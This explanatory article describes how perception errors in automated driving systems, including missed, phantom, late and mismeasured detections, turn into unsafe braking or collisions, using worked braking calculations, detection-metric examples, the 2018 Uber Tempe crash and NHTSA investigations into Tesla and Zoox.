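# How perception errors in autonomous driving systems become unsafe manoeuvres, and how the link is measured

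## How a driving system turns sensor data into a manoeuvre

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Engineers call the automated vehicle under study the ego vehicle. Its perception software uses sensor data to estimate the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the vehicle's own place on a map, and the colour of the traffic light ahead. The planner is the software that uses this estimate to choose a path and a speed. If the estimate is wrong, a planner that works as designed can still choose a path that ends in a collision. Often the error has no consequence, because it concerns an object far from the vehicle's path or lasts a fraction of a second.

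### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

In the classic modular design, separate programs do separate jobs, and each passes a message in a fixed format to the next. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares two such open-source systems that universities and companies often use, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Both have modules for localisation, perception, planning and control.

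Suppose an ego vehicle running Autoware is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a city street, and a stationary car is 45 m ahead in its lane. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 45 / 15 = 3 seconds. To stop 5 m short of the car, the ego vehicle has 40 m in which to brake. This requires a steady deceleration of v²/(2d) = 225/80, or about 2.8 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking.

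A driving system starts by collecting data from its sensors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which presents a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, describes a car with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances. The cameras take 12 images a second and capture colour and edges well but depth poorly. The lidar turns 20 times a second and locates points to within about 2 cm, but its range is only 70 m and it records few points on distant objects. Radar reaches up to 250 m and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, but locates objects less precisely.

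Detection turns this data into objects. In the default set-up of Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, a neural network called CenterPoint takes the lidar points within a square reaching 76.8 m in each direction and outputs boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. It drops any box that scores below 0.35. A second detector groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters without recognising what they are, so it can detect the stopped car even if CenterPoint misses it.

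A tracker then matches detections from one moment to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. It publishes its tracks ten times a second, extrapolated to the time of publication, and keeps a track when one detector misses the object. Prediction extends each track into the future along the map's lanes. The resulting object list gives the class, position, size, heading, speed and predicted paths of everything the system has found. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists three other outputs to the planner: the raw lidar points that belong to obstacles, a grid marking blind spots, and the states of the traffic lights. It also lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal, so later modules have to handle errors.

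Meanwhile, localisation estimates where the ego vehicle is. Autoware matches the current lidar scan to a stored map of lidar points, then combines the match with motion-sensor and wheel-speed readings in a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its uncertainty. Autoware's *Localization component design* gives an error of about 10 cm in places with plenty of structure, such as city streets, and warns of problems in tunnels, under snow cover or where buildings have changed since the mapping. Perception, planning and control use the position estimate.

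The planner uses the object list, signals, map and position to produce a trajectory, which in Autoware's *Planning component design* usually covers the next 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. A small module decides whether to brake. Its rules are on the *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* page of ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software. The module considers an object only if its type is on a set list and the object lies within a set sideways distance of the planned path. The stopped car meets both conditions, so the module inserts a stop point in front of it.

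If the nearest obstacle disappears from the object list, that module also holds it in place for a set time, so a brief dropout does not release the brakes. If stopping would require braking harder than a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because it is not designed for emergency braking. Later detection requires harder braking. If the stopped car had entered the list one second later, the ego vehicle would have needed to brake at 4.5 m/s². With a two-second delay, it would have needed more than 11 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

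Control turns the trajectory into motion. Autoware's *Control component design* describes a controller that computes a target steering angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A gate chooses between this command and any emergency command and limits abnormal values, and an adapter looks up the brake-pedal value that produces the target deceleration on that vehicle. The control stage also runs a separate emergency-braking check. Apollo differs from Autoware more in its algorithms than in its layout. Its planner also receives data about other road users through the prediction output, which contains the obstacles that perception found.

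An end-to-end driving model replaces this chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path. The network doesn't have to plan from an object list, so measuring its perception errors takes other methods. The modular chain remains the default in Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, and even the learned planner that Autoware offers as an alternative takes tracked objects as input.

### From fault to error to failure

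Safety engineers use the terms fault, error and failure to describe how problems spread through such a chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, brought the main definitions together in 2004. A fault is a defect or an outside disturbance. An error is a wrong internal state that a fault produces once activated. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a failure as a deviation of the service a system delivers from correct service. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents the sequence as a chain in which the failure of one part becomes a fault for the next.

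Suppose a car relies on a camera to detect pedestrians, and mud covers part of the lens. The mud is a fault, but it causes no harm until a pedestrian steps into the part of the view it blocks. The detector's confidence score for the pedestrian then falls below the threshold, which is an error inside perception. Perception fails when it outputs an object list without the pedestrian, and that list is an external fault for the planner. The planner computes a trajectory through the pedestrian's position. The vehicle as a whole fails when it follows that trajectory and hits the pedestrian.

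A missed pedestrian detection does not always lead to an unsafe manoeuvre, because the sequence can be interrupted at any stage. A lidar cluster may restore the pedestrian to the object list, the tracker may maintain the pedestrian's track while detections are missing, the emergency-braking check may trigger the brakes, or the pedestrian may already be walking away from the road.

Driving researchers mostly use "perception error" to mean a wrong or missing entry in what the planner receives, which stricter vocabulary calls a failure of perception. The looser usage is practical because different faults can produce the same wrong entry, and one fault can produce different ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insect on a rear camera's lens, from which the software built a surround view with a giant fly apparently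 blocking the scene. Mud on a lens can instead hide a pedestrian. Because only perception's output reaches the planner, the paper studies errors at that interface and leaves their cause open.

### The classes of perception error

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, put the relation in two lines. If W is the set of real objects and E the error, the planner receives W + E, and the vehicle's response is

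R = DP(W + E)

where DP is the driving policy, the rule that turns an object list into behaviour. They divide E into missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and wrong parameters such as position or size. Wrong classes and wrong parameters both misdescribe a real object, so they can share a heading. Lateness and the ego vehicle's own position need headings of their own.

| Class of error | What reaches the planner | Example on the street above |
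|---|---|---|
| Missed detection (false negative) | A real object is absent from the object list | The stopped car is not on the list |
| Phantom object (false positive) | The list contains an object that does not exist | The lane is clear, but the list has a car in it |
| State error | A real object has the wrong position, size, heading, speed or class | The list puts the stopped car one lane to the left |
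| Timing error | A correct entry arrives late | The entry is 0.5 seconds old, and the car is 7.5 m closer than it states |
| Localisation error | The ego vehicle's own position or heading is wrong | Everything the sensors find shifts 1 m sideways against the lanes of the map |

Perception can make similar errors with traffic signals and lane markings. For example, it can miss a red light, report one that is not there, or report the wrong colour.

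The harm a perception error does depends on more than its type. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with injected errors. Missed detections, blind regions, phantom objects, latency and drift in an object's angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in position reduced the minimum distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. These results come from one intersection and one driving policy, and some of the differences between error types might well reverse on a narrow street with parked cars.

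### How detection scores work

The usual way to grade perception leaves the planner out. Human annotators mark the real objects in recorded data, and a program compares the detector's output with their boxes. In nuScenes a detection counts as correct, a true positive (TP), if its class is right and its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre on the ground. Detections without a match are false positives (FP), and real objects without one are false negatives (FN). Then

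precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a scene holds 20 vehicles and the detector lists 21, of which 18 match real vehicles. Precision is 18/21, or 0.86, and recall is 18/20, or 0.90. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP). Caesar and colleagues leave out the parts of the curve where either quantity is below 10%, because the values there are noisy. They match detections to objects by the distance between their centres, because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error leaves no overlap between the detected and true boxes. They compute AP for each of ten classes at four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m), and the mean of these values is the mean average precision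 (mAP).

mAP gives no direct credit for a correct speed or heading. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds five average errors, which Caesar and colleagues compute only on detections that match a real object within 2 m: position in metres, size as one minus the overlap of the aligned boxes, heading in radians, velocity in m/s, and the share of wrong attributes (such as sitting or standing). With mTP for each of these errors averaged over classes,

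NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP))]

Half the score thus depends on finding objects and half on describing them. Two early detectors, the lidar-based PointPillars and the camera-based MonoDIS, had almost the same mAP, 0.305 and 0.304. PointPillars had errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, so its five terms add up to 3.00 and its NDS is (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS reached only 38.4%, mainly because its velocity error was 1.55 m/s. The formula caps that error at 1, so MonoDIS got no credit for velocity, and an error of 15 m/s would have given the same score. The scores remain in use, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out the same matching rule and formula.

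### Two misses with the same score

Suppose the street with the stopped car has 20 cars in all. One detector misses only a car parked 25 m off to the side, and another misses only the stopped car, 45 m ahead in the lane. Neither has any false positives, so both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 19/20. If their confidence scores and boxes are otherwise equally good, their mAP and NDS are the same too.

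The two misses affect the driving differently. Missing the parked car doesn't change the braking decision, because Autoware's obstacle-stop module would have discarded that car anyway as too far from the planned path. But when the system misses the stopped car, the stop point is removed, and the ego vehicle continues at 15 m/s and reaches the car in three seconds unless a later detection or the emergency-braking check triggers braking in time.

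Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested this on nuScenes. They deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance from the ego vehicle in one series and by speed in another. NDS stayed largely the same whichever vehicles they removed. Similarly, mAP gives roughly the same score to a detector that always invents an object directly in front of the ego vehicle and to a detector that always invents one 30 m behind it.

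In the equation R = DP(W + E), a detection score compares W + E with W. It includes neither the driving policy nor the planned path, so it cannot distinguish the two misses. Piazzoni and colleagues note that it also fails to capture duration. Missing ten cars for one frame each lowers recall as much as missing one car for ten consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, however, the consecutive misses leave that car off the list for a full second, in which the ego vehicle covers 15 m. The direction of a position error also matters, because a shift of half a metre sideways can place a car outside the planner's limit, while a shift of half a metre further ahead hardly changes where the ego vehicle stops.

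Detection scores still have some value, because a detector that misses fewer objects of every kind will also miss fewer stopped cars ahead. Experiments are needed to determine how well the scores predict driving in practice.

Such experiments have to include the planner. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its output does not change what happens next. Even if the planner calls for full braking, the next frame shows the street from wherever the human driver had got to. In a closed-loop test, the system drives on a road or in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. If the detector misses a car until it is 20 m away, the outcome depends on whether that distance is enough to avoid a collision. Piazzoni and colleagues ran closed-loop tests by feeding deliberately wrong object lists to Apollo in a simulator. They ran each experiment at least 30 times because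 the errors they introduced were random. Closed-loop testing also has drawbacks. Philion and colleagues note that road tests need a very large number of miles and never repeat the same situation, and that simulators give biased estimates of how a system would perform on real roads.

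## Missed, intermittent and late detections

While a real object is missing from the object list, the planner does not brake for it, and the gap between the vehicle and the object shrinks. The system detects many missed objects before impact, because objects usually become easier to detect as they get closer. The outcome then depends on how much distance is left for braking.

### Stopping distance after a late detection

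Suppose the ego vehicle approaches an object at a closing speed Δv, and the gap is R when the object first enters the list. The brakes act only after a delay t, which runs from the sensor reading to the first braking force. During the delay the gap shrinks by Δv × t. If the vehicle then brakes at a constant deceleration a, it needs Δv/a seconds to match the object's speed. The closing speed averages Δv/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by another Δv²/(2a). The vehicle just avoids contact if these two distances add up to R. Solving for a gives the required deceleration:

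a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for phantom objects. Its equations for missed objects reduce to the same formula when the object's speed is constant. If Δv × t is as large as R, the vehicle reaches the object before the brakes act.

In the example of the street with the stopped car, the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the value that Kaul and colleagues use, the delay alone adds 4.5 m to the required distance.

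| Gap at first detection | Gap when braking starts | Required deceleration | Outcome if the brakes give 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 35.5 m | 3.2 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 25 m | 20.5 m | 5.5 m/s² | Stops in time, with hard braking |
| 15 m | 10.5 m | 10.7 m/s² | Hits the car at about 7.5 m/s |

The impact speed in the last row is √(15² − 2 × 8 × 10.5), or about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). In the earlier braking example, stopping within 40 m required a deceleration of only 2.8 m/s² because that calculation didn't include the delay.

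Rearranging the formula gives the shortest detection distance that still lets the vehicle stop in time. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the vehicle travels 4.5 m during the delay and 14.1 m while braking, so it must detect the stopped car at least 18.6 m away. A miss that begins at 40 m can therefore last 1.4 seconds, or about 14 frames at ten frames a second, before braking can no longer prevent a collision. A miss that ends sooner only makes the vehicle brake harder, although hard braking is itself risky if another car is following closely. If the miss lasts longer, each further metre travelled before detection raises the impact speed. Detection at 10 m would mean a collision at nearly 12 m/s.

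The deadline depends on the square of the closing speed, so the same miss is much less dangerous behind moving traffic. If the car ahead is driving at a steady 10 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the deadline shrinks to about 3 m. The most dangerous misses therefore involve objects that are stationary, slow, crossing or oncoming.

A very long miss does not always require hard braking. Kaul and colleagues describe a case from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded drives, in which the detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds. The required deceleration peaked at 2.4 m/s² in the first five seconds, then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. However, the test was open-loop, so the ego vehicle slowed as recorded, regardless of BEVFusion's output. A planner that relied only on BEVFusion's detections would not have slowed for the missed vehicle,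 and the required deceleration would have kept rising.

### Detections that come and go

Detectors often find an object in some frames and miss it in others. To compensate, the tracker uses one rule for adding objects and another for removing them. It usually confirms a new object only after several matching detections, since a single detection may be noise. If the rule requires detections in three consecutive frames at ten frames a second, the tracker confirms a stopped car 0.2 seconds after its first detection. An ego vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m in that time. If the detector misses the car in the third frame, the count starts again.

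Once the tracker has confirmed an object, it keeps the object through short gaps in detection by extrapolating its motion, and drops it when a gap exceeds a limit. In the version of Autoware that Pham, Costa and colleagues tested in *ADPerf* (2025), the limit was one second. A longer limit bridges longer gaps but also keeps objects on the list after they have gone, and faster confirmation lets more phantom objects through. How often a gap exceeds the limit depends largely on whether the detector's misses come in clusters.

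A gap of a few frames in detecting an object can be enough to cause a collision if the planner replans during it. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) reports such a case in Apollo 7.0. Fuzzing tests software by repeatedly altering its inputs and keeping the alterations that look promising. The paper's tool, SimsV, alters simulated traffic scenes by adding, removing, swapping, moving or turning pedestrians, vehicles and animals, or by changing their speeds. One version kept a new scene if it activated parts of the detection networks that the previous scene had not, and another kept it if Apollo missed more objects on average.

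SimsV produced 1,200 runs of five seconds each, 600 with camera and lidar combined and the rest with one sensor alone. For each object, the researchers computed a perception rate, the share of frames in which Apollo detected it. In the 300 combined-sensor runs guided by network activity, the median rate was 0.8 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians. The researchers then selected runs with undetected or phantom objects close to the ego vehicle's path and extended them to 45 seconds.

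In one of these, Apollo first detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and, while they were undetected, planned a new path that did not account for them. Over the four seconds before the crash, the perception rate was 45%. It rose to 100% about half a second before impact, and Apollo braked, but too late. With a 0.3-second delay, half a second of warning leaves 0.2 seconds of braking, which at 8 m/s² reduces speed by only 1.6 m/s.

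The effect of a detection gap in Apollo depends on when it occurs. According to the documentation that Pham, Yang and Yang cite, Apollo plans a path around a pedestrian whom it detects more than 15 m away. At closer range, it stops temporarily if the pedestrian is on the planned path. A gap while Apollo is choosing the path can keep it from planning around the pedestrian, and a gap at close range prevents the temporary stop. Autoware's obstacle-stop module reduces this risk by keeping an obstacle in place for a set time after detection is lost.

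In one of the eight collisions the researchers observed, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected during the crossing. When they replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo did not collide. Late detection also led to failures other than collisions. In some runs Apollo slowed for a pedestrian but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, and ended up in the wrong lane or, once, against the pavement.

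These runs show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it occurs on real roads. The search favoured scenes that were hard for perception, the researchers extended only the most suspicious ones, and the simulator could not supply Apollo with radar data. In Nascimento and colleagues' intersection simulations, collision odds were also higher with missed detections and latency, which supports the general link but not any particular rate.

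### Computing time as lost distance

A detector can find every object and still cause late braking, because it needs time to process each scan. That time is part of the delay t in the formula. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels another 1.5 m during an extra 0.1 seconds of delay. This has a larger effect when less room is left, raising the required deceleration from 3.2 to 3.3 m/s² if the stopped car is 40 m away at first detection, and from 10.7 to 12.5 m/s² if it is 15 m away.

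Pham, Costa and colleagues measured processing delays in Apollo and Autoware on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. On a sample of nuScenes recordings, Apollo's camera detection took 8 milliseconds on average and its lidar detection 116 milliseconds. Merging the two took another 4 milliseconds. Merging cannot start until the lidar detection finishes, so the faster camera detection does not make the object list available any sooner. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 1.7 m while the lidar detector processes one scan. Autoware's lidar detection averaged 128 milliseconds in simulated traffic, during which a vehicle at the same speed would travel 1.9 m.

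The lidar in nuScenes delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds, much faster than Apollo could process them. When Apollo finishes one scan, it takes the newest and discards any in between, so it dropped 53% of the scans. An object that first becomes visible just after Apollo starts on a scan can't be detected until Apollo has processed that scan and the next one, a delay of about 0.23 seconds or 3.5 m of travel. Processing time per scan also rose with the number of detections, by roughly 0.8 milliseconds per detection in Apollo, so delay tends to be longest in crowded scenes.

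To lengthen such delays, the ADPerf tool adds noise points beside the objects in a lidar scan, inserts copies of objects, or moves objects closer together. Inserting objects had the largest effect, slowing Autoware's CenterPoint detector by 11.5 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 15 m/s travels only 17 cm. Dropped scans also had a small effect on predictions of where other road users would go. With PointPillars, the detector in Apollo, noise moved the predicted end positions by up to 0.34 m. At most two scans in a row were lost, which left the prediction software with plenty of history, and only 18.5% of the cars in the test scenes were moving.

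The effect was much larger when Autoware drove in a simulator. In the original scenario, the ego vehicle travelled 60 m, changed lanes among eight other vehicles and reached its destination in 30 seconds. With four more vehicles in the adjacent lane, the share of frames that took longer than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the ego vehicle stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe.

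Pham, Costa and colleagues traced this to the tracker's one-second limit. With more frames dropped, some vehicles went undetected for longer than that, and the tracker deleted them. When the detector found them again, the tracker treated them as new objects with no past positions, so the prediction software forecast their paths badly. Because the vehicles didn't follow those forecasts, the planner kept recomputing its path, which took so much computing power that the ego vehicle froze. The researchers present this run as representative of several. Four more vehicles also make a lane change harder regardless of delay, so the run is better evidence of how delay can lead to lost tracks than of how often it does.

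### The Tempe crash of 2018

Lost motion history also played a part in the first pedestrian death in a collision with an automated test vehicle. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a stretch of road four lanes wide, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's logs in report HAR-19/03.

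Uber's system detected her by radar 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was over 100 m away, and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its label for her. The first three columns of the table come from the NTSB's timeline. The last column is calculated with the formula above, using a 0.3-second delay, the NTSB's speeds and distances estimated from those speeds.

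| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Deceleration needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 2 |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | 2 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | 3 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 3 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | 5 |
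| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 5 |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | 9 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | More than 11 |

Two design choices turned the changing labels into wrong predictions. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not use them to detect that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from a typical goal for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. If the system had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted a crossing from her observed speed, but the NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

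At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected that the object was partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around it on the right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, towards the planned path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency.

The system still didn't brake. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and just under two seconds before impact the SUV passed the last point at which braking at that rate could have stopped it in time. When a situation required harder braking, the system held off for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the suppression began,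 and during that second the SUV covered nearly 19 of the remaining 22 m or so. When the second ended and braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, about 17 m/s.

Tempe police calculated that the SUV could have braked at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. If it had started to respond 1.2 seconds before impact and braked this hard after a 0.3-second delay, the same calculation as for the stopped car gives an impact speed of roughly 9 or 10 m/s. The perception and prediction errors therefore left too little distance for ordinary braking to avoid the crash, and the suppression then used up most of the distance in which hard braking could have made it less severe.

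Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car slowed enough to give her time to walk clear. This result is less certain than the timeline, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors.

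The NTSB attributed the crash to more than software. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also criticised Uber for an inadequate safety culture and for removing the second operator from its test vehicles.

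After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limit allows even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's claim is plausible because, given the SUV's distance from her at four seconds, it could have stopped in time by braking at only about 3 m/s².

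### When the sensors can't see far enough

Fog, smoke, dust and sun glare shorten the distance at which a system can detect objects, so the planner has to reduce speed in advance. If cameras can detect a stopped car only 20 m ahead, a vehicle with a 0.3-second delay and maximum braking of 3 m/s² must drive at about 10 m/s or slower to stop in time. The system must first recognise that its view has worsened, and it can't tell this from an empty object list alone, because the list is also empty when the road is clear.

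This problem is central to an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

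NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises a stage of the agency's investigation that closed on 18 March 2026, by which time the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency added that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

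A late alert is especially dangerous when a human has to brake. If an alert sounds 40 m from a stopped car at 15 m/s and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the required deceleration is 6.4 m/s², twice what the automated system would have needed. If it sounds at 25 m, the driver has only 2.5 m left when braking begins, which is too short for any car to stop.

NHTSA has alleged, but not established, that these crashes amount to a safety defect, which it defines as a failure of the visibility-monitoring software to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla began developing an update to that software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *Just Auto* that the analysis covers 3.2 million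 vehicles and is a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Several of the questions concern the delay in the formula. NHTSA asked how long FSD takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

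On 20 June 2026 a robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had coned off. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with remote guidance from an employee. Zoox acknowledged a fault in its software, and in July 2026 it recalled its whole fleet. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the recall report, filed with NHTSA as 26E044, which states that the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke" and so allow a vehicle to enter an area of low visibility. The article mentions no collision or injury, and notes that such recalls typically require only a brief pause in service while the company updates the vehicles' software.

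## Phantom objects and wrongly measured objects

If perception misses an object, the ego vehicle may run into it. A phantom object, which perception detects although nothing is there, makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, and the traffic behind may hit the ego vehicle. Wrong measurements of a real object can cause either kind of harm. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, sort these errors by whether they make the scene look more or less dangerous than it is. Placing a car too close or underestimating its speed has much the same effect as detecting a phantom, while placing it too far away or overestimating its speed has much the same effect as missing it.

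### Where phantoms come from

Reflections are one source of phantom objects. A lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, and the software places a point at the corresponding distance in the direction the lidar fired. Suppose a pulse hits a glass shopfront 10 m away, bounces to a pedestrian standing 6 m from the glass, and returns the same way. The software then places a point 16 m away, behind the glass. With enough such points, the detector reports a person there. At a street corner, the space behind the glass can include the road the vehicle is about to turn into. *MirrorGuard* (2026) explains that a point's position doesn't reveal that its pulse took a detour.

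Most commercial lidars reduce the returning light to a few points, but the full signal contains more clues. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) recorded the light's brightness over time and trained a network to sort each peak into object, glass, ghost or noise. Removing the ghosts cut the false detections they caused by a factor of 50. The researchers chose places with a lot of glass, such as office floors and building entrances, so the gain on an ordinary road would probably be smaller. They also note that more sensitive lidars detect objects further away but pick up more of the weak reflections that appear as ghosts.

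Many surfaces that look dull to the eye act as mirrors for radar, and their reflections can make it detect objects that aren't there. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) labels several types of these false objects. Overhead structures cause a different problem, because many car radars measure height poorly. A bridge 4.5 m above the radar and 100 m ahead is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal, so its echo can look like that of a stationary vehicle in the lane. At 30 m the angle is 8.5 degrees and the confusion is less likely, but the automated vehicle may already have braked by then.

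A camera-based detector can mistake a dark shadow on the road for an object. The tracker can also create a phantom from a real object that is no longer where the tracker places it. If a car ahead turns into a driveway and disappears behind a hedge, a tracker that keeps undetected objects for up to one second may continue to extrapolate the car's motion along the lane for that long.

### How the danger passes to the traffic behind

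The planner treats a phantom like a real object. If a stationary phantom appears 25 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, the formula for required deceleration gives 5.5 m/s², the same as for a real stopped car. If the phantom covers only part of the lane, the planner may steer around it, which is dangerous if a real vehicle is alongside. A phantom that persists in front of a stationary vehicle can keep it from moving off.

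Most phantoms disappear before the vehicle stops. The danger then depends on how much speed the ego vehicle has lost and how closely others are following. Suppose the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes exactly as the ego vehicle did. The gap between them shrinks by

lost gap = speed lost × reaction time

Half a second of braking at 5.5 m/s² slows the ego vehicle by 2.7 m/s and shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by about 4 m. If the ego vehicle brakes from 15 m/s to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 22.5 m, and the vehicle behind hits it if the initial gap was shorter than that.

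Oboril and colleagues considered two cars travelling at 130 km/h, with the front one braking at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm, and calculated how long the alarm must last to cause a collision likely to injure people seriously. A one-second alarm is enough only if the second car is less than 20 m behind, a gap it covers in just over half a second. They concluded that phantom objects matter less than missed detections for lane following on German motorways. This may not hold on city streets, where cyclists and motorcyclists often ride close behind cars.

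A long-lasting phantom can also do harm without causing hard braking. Kaul and colleagues describe one that the tracker AB3DMOT kept ahead of the ego vehicle for 19 seconds in a nuScenes recording. The phantom never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but over the 19 seconds the unnecessary braking added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed, which they call False Speed Reduction. The ego vehicle was travelling at about 8 m/s, so a planner that braked for the phantom would have brought it almost to a stop.

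In the three systems that Kaul and colleagues tested on nuScenes, between 76% and 93% of phantom tracks required a total slowdown of less than 1 m/s. A phantom is harmless if it lies away from the planned path, vanishes before the planner acts on it, or travels ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed or faster. Even a hard stop for a phantom causes no collision if the road is empty.

### The official record of phantom braking

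In the best-documented case, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 after Tesla owners reported that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead while driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints, no crashes and an estimated 416,000 vehicles.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. By then the case covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) counts 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's records, and still no crashes or injuries. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

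The formula for the lost gap helps explain why there were no crashes. If the car ahead slows by 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 8.9 m/s), a following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds loses 7 to 13 m of the gap. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 30 m/s has 60 m.

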